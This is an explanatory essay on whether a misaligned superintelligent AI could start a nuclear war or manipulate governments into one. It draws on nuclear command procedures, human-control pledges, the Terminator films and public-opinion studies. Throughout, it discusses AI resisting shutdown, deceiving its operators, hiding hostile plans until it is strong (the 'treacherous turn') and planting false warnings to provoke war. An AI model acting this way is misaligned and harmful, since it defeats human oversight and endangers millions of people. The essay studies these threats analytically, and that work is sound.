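# Would a superintelligent AI start a war, or manipulate humans into a nuclear one? The Skynet picture and the serious threat models

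## What is the difference between an AI that attacks and an AI that gets humans to attack?

In the Terminator films, a military computer named Skynet uses nuclear weapons against the humans who try to switch it off. An AI that wanted humans out of its way might instead give two nuclear powers reasons to fight each other, without controlling the weapons itself. Both scenarios would be deadly, but they differ in most other ways, including the abilities the AI would need and the safeguards that might stop it.

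A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and persuasion. No existing system meets that definition. But according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because the president thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. An American official who talks about SI in the military may just mean a targeting program.

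A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The usual argument for expecting a misaligned AI to attempt a takeover is that very different goals share the same useful intermediate steps, so the AI doesn't need to be malicious. Steve Omohundro made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether an AI's goal is to cure a disease or to win at chess, it will do better with more computers and more freedom to act, and it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. A capable planner therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no survival instinct.

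That argument describes a tendency. It applies most strongly to an AI that plans far ahead towards an open-ended goal, and very little to one with a small job and a deadline. Critics doubt that training produces single-minded planners at all. A reason to seek power is also not necessarily a reason to seek war, since an AI might gain more by making people depend on it.

### Four routes to war

In a direct attack, the AI itself uses force against humans, with weapons or machines it controls. For example, an AI that has taken over a fleet of armed drones might turn them on the soldiers who come to shut down its data centre.

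In an induced war, the AI deliberately gets human governments to fight each other. It might forge intercepted messages to persuade one government that its rival is about to attack. Cold War strategists similarly worried that a third country would trick the superpowers into fighting each other, which they called a "catalytic" war.

An AI could cause a war by mistake, without planning one. For example, a program that reads satellite data could mistake a research rocket for an attack, the officers on duty could trust the program, and a president could retaliate.

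A war over AI could start without any AI malfunctioning. If one state decided that its rival was months away from an AI that would dominate everybody else, it might bomb the rival's data centres while it still could.

| Route | Who decides to fight | Who intends the war | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | The AI | The AI | Control weapons or machines, and withstand the human response |
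| Induced war | Human leaders, on beliefs that the AI has planted | The AI | Deceive or persuade leaders, or corrupt their information, without exposure |
| War by AI error | Human leaders, on a mistaken output | Nobody | Very little: people need only trust it when it is wrong |
| War over AI | Human leaders | Human leaders | Nothing yet: leaders need only fear what a rival's AI will do |

Some cases fit more than one category. Skynet, for example, fires American missiles at Russia and counts on the Russian reply to kill its enemies at home. Other cases are hard to tell apart. To the people who have to respond, a false alarm that an AI planted looks exactly like one it caused by mistake, and they might never find out which it was.

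Intent still matters a great deal for prevention. A second, independent check will usually catch an honest error, which is no more likely to happen at a bad moment than at any other time. An AI that intends to deceive people can wait for a crisis and target the second check too.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch, and how fast

In the United States the process starts with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Some minutes later, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and England should detect the missiles as they climb above the horizon. Officers want both detections before they report an attack with high confidence, a double check the military calls "dual phenomenology". Sunlight on high cloud can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but it won't show up on radar, because the two instruments rely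 on different physics.

Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado, then have a few minutes at most to judge how far to trust the warning. If they think it may be real, the Pentagon's command centre opens a conference call with the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options, most of which planners drew up long before. Only the president may order a launch, and he doesn't need the advisers' agreement. He proves his identity with a code from a card he carries, and the Pentagon sends a short coded order to the crews. Land-based missiles can leave their silos minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can call them back.

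A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that or less. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence analyst Singer (2026) estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response. Detecting and assessing the attack and transmitting the order take up part of that time, so the president has even less time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes.

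Singer thinks hypersonic boost-glide weapons, which steer around sensors and defences on their way to the target, cut the whole window to less than ten minutes. For a long-range attack on the United States, that is probably too strong. These weapons also launch on rockets, which infrared satellites would detect as usual. But radar confirmation would come much later. That is still serious, because it leaves the president with one kind of evidence instead of two.

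The countdown is also partly a matter of choice. A president who waits may lose the missiles in the silos, but American submarines at sea should survive and could retaliate hours or days later. American procedure allows a president to order nuclear use even when no attack is under way, as in a slow crisis with no deadline and no radar track to check.

It would be harder for an AI to fire American missiles itself than to get a president to fire them. To fire them itself, it would have to forge a valid order or defeat the crews and locks. To get a president to do it, the AI would have to change what the president believes. Besides warnings from sensors, presidents form their beliefs from intelligence reports, phone calls from allies and television, none of which goes through NORAD.

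Russia has a comparable chain of satellites, radars and advisers. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase that links them to the command system, and outsiders disagree about whether the president needs the others' consent. Russia also has Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union brought it into service in 1985, in case an American first strike killed the leadership before it could order a response. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who worked on the system, describes it as semi-automatic. The leaders switch it on in a crisis. It then monitors for signs of nuclear explosions on home soil, such as seismic shocks and flashes of light, and for a break in the links to the general staff. If it detects both, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker, who can launch rockets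 that fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet designers considered a version with no crew but, according to Hoffman, their superiors rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. How much Russia has modernised it since is not public.

Perimeter is about as close as the real world has come to Skynet, though the resemblance is weak. It began as 1980s automation with no AI, and people both switch it on and fire. It may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow his death can wait to see whether a warning is real. But it may also leave the last decision to a few officers in a bunker who know almost nothing beyond what their instruments display.

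Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", according to Singer, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi Jinping, can order a launch. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so nobody could have launched within minutes. The Pentagon believes that China is now moving towards a force that could launch on warning of an attack, and estimates that its stockpile, in the low 600s through 2024, will pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. As China gets closer to launching on warning, its leader will increasingly face the same few minutes to decide as an American president.

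### The human-control rules

Several governments have promised that only humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No treaty binds any nuclear-armed state to that promise. Even if every state kept it, the promise would cover only part of the problem, because a leader who ordered a launch on forged evidence would still be a human making the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in an interview for VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

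In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence authorization act that became law in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The section sets no penalty and creates no inspector. Singer counts it among the laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions", but this overstates its scope. The section protects the validation of orders and the execution of the president's decision, and puts no explicit limit on AI that shapes the decision beforehand. Congress even welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, reads it in much the same way in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying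 that AI may be used in early warning while a human keeps the final authorization.

On 16 November 2024, a month before the act became law, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement that gave neither side a way to check on the other. Singer thinks they agreed easily because neither leader would ever have considered giving that decision away. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned AI for nuclear decisions. The study is decent evidence about ordinary procurement but weaker evidence about nuclear command, where a military would be unlikely to seek bids publicly.

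The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies committing to this. It also expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which roughly describes what an AI would try to produce if it wanted humans to start a war.

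The General Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but its resolutions aren't binding. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained.

Those votes don't show support for machine launch. Britain and France already had a policy of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and the word "informing" makes their pledge broader than section 1638 because it also covers the evidence that reaches the leader. American delegates had objected to a separate resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote on nuclear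 command as part of the same outlook. Washington seems to object more to outside rules in general than to this particular one.

In 2026 governments mostly restated the principle that humans must make nuclear decisions. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an obvious place to seek a stronger commitment, ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). Many participants stressed the principle at a UN exchange in Geneva in June (Arms Control Association, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). India, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, endorsed it at the UN on 19 October (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

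Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in full in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This appears to go well beyond the Biden–Xi statement because it also covers conventional operations. But the only source for it is Bessent's description, and VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI "under human control", with no mention of military action. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. He, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a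 joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought, but Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects.

An earlier, less dramatic agreement may prove more useful. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. If the two governments can ask each other about a strange signal, they have some chance of catching a false alarm, whoever or whatever caused it, provided that someone answers and is believed.

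On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to guarantee human control of their arsenals. All nine boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

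## What does Skynet do in the films, and is it a fair picture of AI risk?

The plot of the Terminator films starts when the American government takes people out of its nuclear defences and puts Skynet in charge, which the human-control rules forbid. For decades people have used the Skynet comparison to explain the danger of AI, promote concern about it or laugh at it, often without remembering the plot clearly. Skynet's motive and the way it gets control of the weapons change from one film to the next.

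### What Skynet does

There is very little AI in *The Terminator* (1984). The characters say "Skynet" only twice, according to the BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears*, and most of the film is a chase. A robot in the shape of a man has come back from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to the leader of the human resistance. Kyle Reese, a soldier who has followed it to protect her, explains the background in a few lines. The survivors of a nuclear war didn't know who had started it, but it was the new defence computers, which were connected to everything and "trusted to run it all". The system "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and it chose extermination in a microsecond.

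Reese never explains what Skynet was supposed to do. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Matthew Yglesias defends the comparison and assumes that Skynet's makers told it to eliminate threats and that it counted everybody as a threat. If so, the first film's Skynet would have followed its instructions too well. That's a reasonable guess, but the script doesn't settle it.

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a Terminator reprogrammed to help the humans gives a longer and different account. The company Cyberdyne fits its computers to stealth bombers, which then fly uncrewed with a perfect record. Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires its missiles at Russia, starting a nuclear war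 that kills three billion people. Sarah's son John asks why it would attack Russia, since the Russians are friends now. The Terminator replies, "Because Skynet knows that the Russian counterattack will eliminate its enemies over here," as quoted by both IMDb and Slow Boring.

The best-known direct attack by an AI in fiction therefore also involves provoking humans into war. Skynet controls only the American missiles, so it uses them to provoke Russia into firing its own. It doesn't need to fake a warning. Officers in Moscow would see a real attack on both satellite and radar, so the cross-check that catches false alarms would confirm it. They would be wrong only about who gave the order. The American president could phone to explain, but that wouldn't stop the missiles, and a president who had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

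Skynet is more cunning in *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003). The Air Force general in charge of the programme, Robert Brewster, doesn't think people understand the system well enough to give it access to the nuclear arsenal, as Defense.info's *The Future of War* (2019) recounts. When a mysterious computer virus spreads around the world, his superiors press him to activate Skynet because they think nothing else can stop the virus, and he gives in. But Skynet is behind the virus, and has created the emergency to trick the military into granting it autonomy, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 3*. It turns the laboratory's robots on the staff and launches the missiles. The heroes look for a central computer to destroy but find there isn't one, because Skynet has spread as software through the world's networks.

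This is still a direct attack, since Skynet doesn't try to make two governments fight, but it gets its weapons by deceiving the people who guard them. Brewster's caution works like a rule that keeps humans in control, and it fails in the first emergency, when waiting begins to look more dangerous than handing over control. An AI trying to provoke a war would need to put a president in much the same position.

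### Other films, other routes

One predecessor of Skynet was Colossus, the computer in a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones and a film made a few years later. The scientist Charles Forbin designs Colossus to control America's defences. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, it soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and stops obeying commands. The two computers demand to be linked and begin exchanging ideas that no human can follow. When the president orders the link cut, both fire nuclear missiles, then threaten to fire more to impose a new order on mankind for its own good (Moria, *Colossus*). Colossus tells people that they can obey and live or disobey and die (University of Sydney film review, 2022).

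Colossus attacks directly, but its main tool is blackmail, according to HiLobrow's *KLAATU YOU (41)* (2020). It wants to rule people, so it has a reason to leave most of them alive. It illustrates an AI takeover better than Skynet does because it gains lasting control of the world with far less destruction. In the plot, two rival states' AIs also side with each other against both governments, a possibility the Terminator films leave out.

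*WarGames* (1983) is mostly about war caused by AI error. A teenager looking for unreleased video games breaks into a military computer and starts a simulated nuclear war. Officers at NORAD see Soviet missiles on their screens and get ready to retaliate. NZCity groups the film with *The Terminator* as a product of Cold War dread and anxiety about fast technological change. A similar false alarm had already happened in November 1979, when a test scenario on NORAD's computers appeared on the live warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of one.

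Later in *WarGames* the computer tries to launch America's real missiles. It can do this because the Air Force removed the crews from the silos after too many refused to turn their keys in a drill. The computer is trying to win the game that the boy started, which it doesn't distinguish from a real war, and it has no grudge against anyone. This is closer to what researchers mean by a misaligned AI than anything in the first Terminator film.

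In the last two Mission: Impossible films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity relies much more on deception than Skynet does. At the start of the first film, it makes the crew of a Russian submarine believe that another submarine is attacking them. They fire a torpedo at the nonexistent submarine, and the torpedo turns round and sinks their own. By the second film, people can't trust anything they see on a screen, and the Entity is taking over one country's nuclear arsenal after another. It intends to attack directly by firing the weapons itself. It also wants access to a secure bunker where its code would survive, since a nuclear war could harm the AI too.

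The Entity nearly causes a different war by accident. The American president's advisers urge her to bomb the other nuclear powers before the Entity can use their missiles. She refuses, but for a while war is most likely to start because people are afraid of what an AI might do next.

### The case against the comparison

People who worry about AI and people who don't have both complained about Skynet, for opposite reasons. The sceptics think the film makes a silly idea seem plausible. An older BBC article, quoted by Slow Boring, compared the influence of such films to that of *Jaws* on opinions about sharks. In the same article, Edward Grefenstette, then a researcher at Facebook, said that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, quoted by the BBC, thinks the film makes people worry about things they probably needn't and distracts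 them from problems they should address.

Neither complaint is strong evidence that the danger is unreal. Yglesias replied that the article's experts had mainly pointed out how different a chess program is from a general intelligence, which nobody disputes. The point was also stronger before a single model could write software, sit exams and hold a conversation. Wooldridge's argument about distraction would be good if the risk of a takeover were known to be tiny, but the two camps disagree about whether it is.

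Some critics believe AI is dangerous but think Skynet misrepresents the danger. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on aligning advanced AI, set out the usual objection in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that an advanced AI probably won't "wake up" or be malicious, and that imagining otherwise treats it too much like a person. It would pursue whatever goal it had, such as making paperclips or winning an election, and could wipe out humanity as a side effect of using every available resource.

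Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that whether a machine is conscious makes no difference to what it will do, and that we should fear its competence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, lists as myths about AI the worries that machines will turn evil or become conscious, and the idea that robots are the main concern. A misaligned AI could do great harm through an internet connection, without a body.

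The films' robots may do the most harm to public understanding of AI risk. The BBC notes that picture editors routinely put the Terminator's chrome skull on articles about AI. Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to bring the subject to public attention, has said that his wife teases him about "the Terminator and the robot army". In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell said he had tried and failed to get journalists to stop using the picture, because he thought it led people to believe that autonomous weapons were science fiction when companies were already selling them.

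Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Muehlhauser's institute, objects to any argument from films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) he points out that screenwriters pick events because they make a good story, so a film is no evidence of how likely those events are. Yet viewers remember films almost as they would historical cases and reason from them, asking whether the future will be like *The Terminator* or like *The Matrix* as if those were the only options. His argument also answers sceptics who like to joke that an AI attack is the plot of a film, since its appearance in a film is no evidence that it won't happen.

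The Skynet comparison can also be embarrassing, partly because the films involve time travel. A busy official or engineer who hears "like the Terminator" may decide that the speaker got the worry from a film and stop listening.

### The case for it

In March 2021 Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper on a podcast whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was "for real". Piper, who takes AI risk seriously, said the danger didn't look much like the film, where "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. The pseudonymous blogger skluug argued in *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022) that this was the wrong answer.

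The essay's best point is that nobody in the first two films attributes hatred to Skynet. Reese says it saw people as a threat, and the Terminator says it fought back when they tried to pull the plug. This is the standard argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. skluug suspects critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech calling humanity a plague. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills for much the same reason as Skynet, because the crew have discussed disconnecting it and it believes this would endanger the mission.

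Piper was wrong about what the films show and skluug is right, but that doesn't fully answer Muehlhauser. Skynet kills people because they can hurt it, while in Muehlhauser's account people die because they are in the way of something else or made of something useful. This difference matters for predicting a war, because an AI that fears humans has less reason to attack them once it is safe from them, but one that wants their land and power stations still has a reason to attack.

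skluug reduces the case for concern to two claims, that people may build an AI more powerful than they are and that it may not share their goals. Both are in the film, and on this view a newcomer needs nothing else. They don't quite get as far as extermination, though, because a powerful AI with strange goals might have no reason to bother with humans. The scene with the plug supplies that reason, so the film contains a better argument than the summary does.

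Candour is another reason to admit the resemblance. Anyone who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines killing everybody, will leave listeners wondering what the difference is. skluug gives an example of how the urge to deny the resemblance can mislead a writer. Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote an article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", based on two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the more violent one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as "a central example", and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

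The essay's author later agreed that it had been too idealistic to call rejection of the comparison "fundamentally dishonest", since whether one thing is "like" another is a matter of emphasis and many conversations are too short for the full explanation. The author also said the essay's most glaring flaw was that it didn't deal with the robots. A person who hears "yes, like Terminator" will probably picture a metal skeleton walking over human skulls, when the useful picture is of researchers stuck on a technical problem.

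Even so, the author preferred the film to Piper's suggested alternative, the tobacco company Philip Morris, which might leave an audience with nothing in mind. By then the disagreement was about audiences. Voters may need something vivid, but that may put off engineers and officials. Nobody in the exchange had tested how either group responds.

Yglesias took up the essay and distinguished more carefully between the films' robots and their AI risk. He argues that the risk "has nothing to do with Schwarzenegger" and everything to do with the nuclear war that Skynet starts offscreen. He suggests that a researcher who gets the Terminator question at a party should say "basically", rule out the androids with shotguns and then describe Skynet. This is good advice, and it answers most of the critics' objections about robots. He is less convincing when he takes complacent researchers' irritation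 as a sign that worried ones should embrace the films. The irritation shows that complacent researchers think the films frighten people, but not that the films are accurate.

He also admires the politics of the series. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor thinks she can prevent the war by destroying one company's research, but in *Terminator 3* we learn that she only delayed it. Slow Boring argues that this reflects how military rivalry works, because the Pentagon won't give up such research while Russia and China continue theirs, and an American ban would just pass the lead to China. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes do prevent Skynet, but a different AI built for cyberwarfare takes its place.

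That is a fair description of the pressure on governments, but the films are poor evidence for it. Skynet keeps returning mainly because studios wanted sequels. Yglesias also treats agreement between the rivals as hopeless, but the United States and China have since begun to negotiate over military AI, though they have put little in writing.

### Which parts of the plot hold up

Some parts of the plot are easy to sort.

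| Part of the plot | Does it match current concern? |
|---|---|
| A good record with crewless bombers persuades Congress to trust the system with far more | Yes. People readily rely on a machine that has worked well so far |
| Skynet fakes an emergency so that officers will give it control | Yes. An AI could try this with no weapons of its own |
| There is no central computer to destroy | Partly. Software can copy itself, but the most capable models need a great deal of specialised hardware |
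| Humanoid robots hunt people one by one | No. A chase film needs an actor, and an AI that wanted to kill people would have better tools |
| Machines travel through time | No |

Whether by luck or knowledge, Cameron made Skynet a neural network, a program that learns from experience through a web of simple connected units, at a time when most researchers preferred to write the rules by hand. According to the BBC, Geoffrey Hinton, who was then helping to revive neural networks and is now one of the best-known people warning about them, enjoyed the film in 1984 and was pleased that it made the technology look promising. Today's leading AI systems are also neural networks. Their developers train them and then have to find out by experiment what they have made, which puts them in roughly the same position as Skynet's operators in August 1997.

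Skynet's self-awareness is harder to judge. If it means that the computer begins to have feelings, Russell is right that the plot doesn't need it. But an AI can't resist a shutdown unless it can work out that it is a program, that people run it and that they are about to switch it off. It could know all this without feeling anything. The operators in *Terminator 2* may be panicking about the wrong thing, but it is reasonable to worry when a system comes to understand its own situation.

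The BBC draws too sharp a contrast between the Skynets of the first two films. It describes the first as the kind of AI that Bostrom warns about, one that carries out careless instructions to a ruinous extreme, like the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. It says the second acts out of self-interest and fits the layperson's idea of a selfish, resentful machine. But nothing in the dialogue of *Terminator 2* suggests resentment, and a broom that could foresee the sorcerer breaking the spell would also have a reason to stop him, because it couldn't fetch any more water afterwards.

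Skynet's timing is the least convincing part of its behaviour. It attacks when its operators try to shut it down, before it has a robot army, so it has to improvise with the missiles it controls. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI with hostile plans would behave well while it was weak and strike only once it expected to win, which he calls a "treacherous turn". Such an AI would hide anything that might alarm its operators. The Skynet of *Terminator 3*, which hides behind a virus until a general gives it control of military systems, is much closer to this. However, an AI that was about to lose everything might attack early despite poor odds, so the version in *Terminator 2* (1991) isn't absurd.

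The films also show a single system that becomes dangerous within weeks. skluug considers this faithful to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind, but concedes that other researchers expect something else. In Christiano's scenarios, many systems spread through the economy and the armed forces over years, and people come to depend on them before anything goes wrong. Events since then have fit Christiano's version better. Several competing companies build the most capable models and release new ones every few months, and ordinary people use them at work. A Skynet that grew out of this would not be a secret Pentagon project, and either someone would have to connect it to the weapons or it would have to gain access itself.

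That connection is the biggest weakness of *Terminator 2* as a forecast. Its nuclear war depends on Congress handing the launch decision to a machine, and no nuclear-armed state has said it wants to do this. Anyone who takes the film as the whole danger could conclude that keeping humans in charge of the launch is enough. That rule would have stopped Skynet in that film, but not in *Terminator 3*, where it persuades a human to change the rule, and it would not have stopped the Entity, which manipulates what the humans in charge believe.

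The war that follows is mostly there for the audience's sake. As skluug says, there would be no film if the humans didn't stand a chance. In the opening titles of the first film, which Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* reproduces, the machines' war on mankind has "raged for decades", and by 2029 the humans are winning. Skynet's machines never do anything especially clever in all that time, whereas a superintelligence would presumably start an open war only if it had found a way to win. A resistance might stand a chance against a weaker AI that attacked too soon, and the humans would probably begin by cutting off the electricity.

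## Does science fiction change what the public and governments fear?

skluug and Yglesias argued about how audiences react to the Skynet comparison, but neither had any data on audiences. Some data exists, and people use it to support three different claims: that fiction supplies the pictures people use when they think about AI, that it changes how likely or serious they think a danger is, and that it changes what governments do. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others. Someone can picture a chrome skeleton whenever they hear "AI" and still worry mainly about their job.

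### The pictures people have

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition, involving computers that think, learn or make decisions. A quarter mentioned robots, which the researchers considered less accurate because many robots aren't very intelligent and AI doesn't need a body.

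Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, possibly because of the question's wording, and two named *The Terminator*. People often forget where they got an idea, so this is weak evidence for or against the influence of films.

An experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues gives more direct evidence. Participants who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer, though not necessarily more accurate, understanding of such robots than participants who watched a different film. People with a clearer understanding also tended to associate the robots more closely with themselves, so a robot film may not make robots more frightening.

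Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. But they were describing the stories in circulation and could only guess how audiences interpreted them.

### From pictures to beliefs

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of drawing on fears that come from films. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, has some sympathy with the opponents. In his book *Army of None*, he wonders whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes this passage and goes further. It asserts that science fiction has influenced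 the public more than most researchers realise, but neither ICDS nor Scharre offers a measurement of that influence.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tried to measure science fiction's effect on public opinion about autonomous weapons in a study published in 2018. As they explain in Good Authority, a political science website, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. They tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also asked half the sample the film questions first, so that those people would have science fiction in mind when they answered the questions about weapons. Neither the phrase nor the question order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

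The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more than others did, especially if they had just answered the film questions. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figure for it in their summary. Because they controlled the order of the questions, the reminder probably did harden the heavy viewers' opinions, although a sample of 1,000 may not have included many of them. The evidence that science fiction itself caused the opposition is weaker, because the researchers didn't assign how much of it people watched. Whatever draws someone to *The Terminator* might also make them wary of armed machines.

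When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference to support for a ban, and concluded that people fear the weapons themselves. She does think the name affects how the press covers the campaign.

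Practical arguments seem to have more effect than the label. Michael Horowitz's reply to her, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), reported that public support for the weapons rises when people hear that they are more necessary. People's opinions can evidently still change after decades of Terminator films.

News can shift people's beliefs about AI slightly, at least for the duration of a survey. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised people's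 ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 points wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These effects are small, and they came from real headlines that the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of *The New York Times*. Readers have more reason to believe a newspaper than a film, so one film could well have a smaller effect on the same beliefs, though a film also lasts two hours and people remember it for years.

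Even people who fear powerful AI may not be thinking of a war. Cave and colleagues gave respondents eight short statements about what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. Here are the results for four of the eight.

| What AI might do | Had heard this before | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
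| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make us rely too much on machines and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |

The last three columns count only people who answered near one end of a ten-point scale. Fewer people had heard the prediction about smarter weapons than the one about powerful computers, but more believed it. This suggests that repetition alone isn't enough to make a story believable.

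The survey didn't mention an AI starting a war, so someone who worried about computers becoming "more powerful than us" could have been picturing Skynet or a bank's software turning down a loan. More recent polls often have the same gap. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that it could stir up political chaos. They also opposed letting the government use AI to choose targets for military strikes, by 48% to 24%. That opposition suggests unease about giving military decisions to machines, but it doesn't show whether people fear an AI that attacks them, one that tricks governments into a war, or one that makes a mistake.

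Warnings of extinction are also a poor way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs, strained relationships and damage to mental health, raised concern more than extinction did. They want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they think extinction warnings have failed to produce lasting pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. If killer-robot films had made the public ready to believe in an AI apocalypse, campaigners should have found people easier to mobilise.

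### Two presidents at Camp David

Scholars often say that popular culture affects international policy, but Carpenter points out in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that they rarely check this against observations of policymaking. The best-documented case involving a dangerous computer is *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military system.

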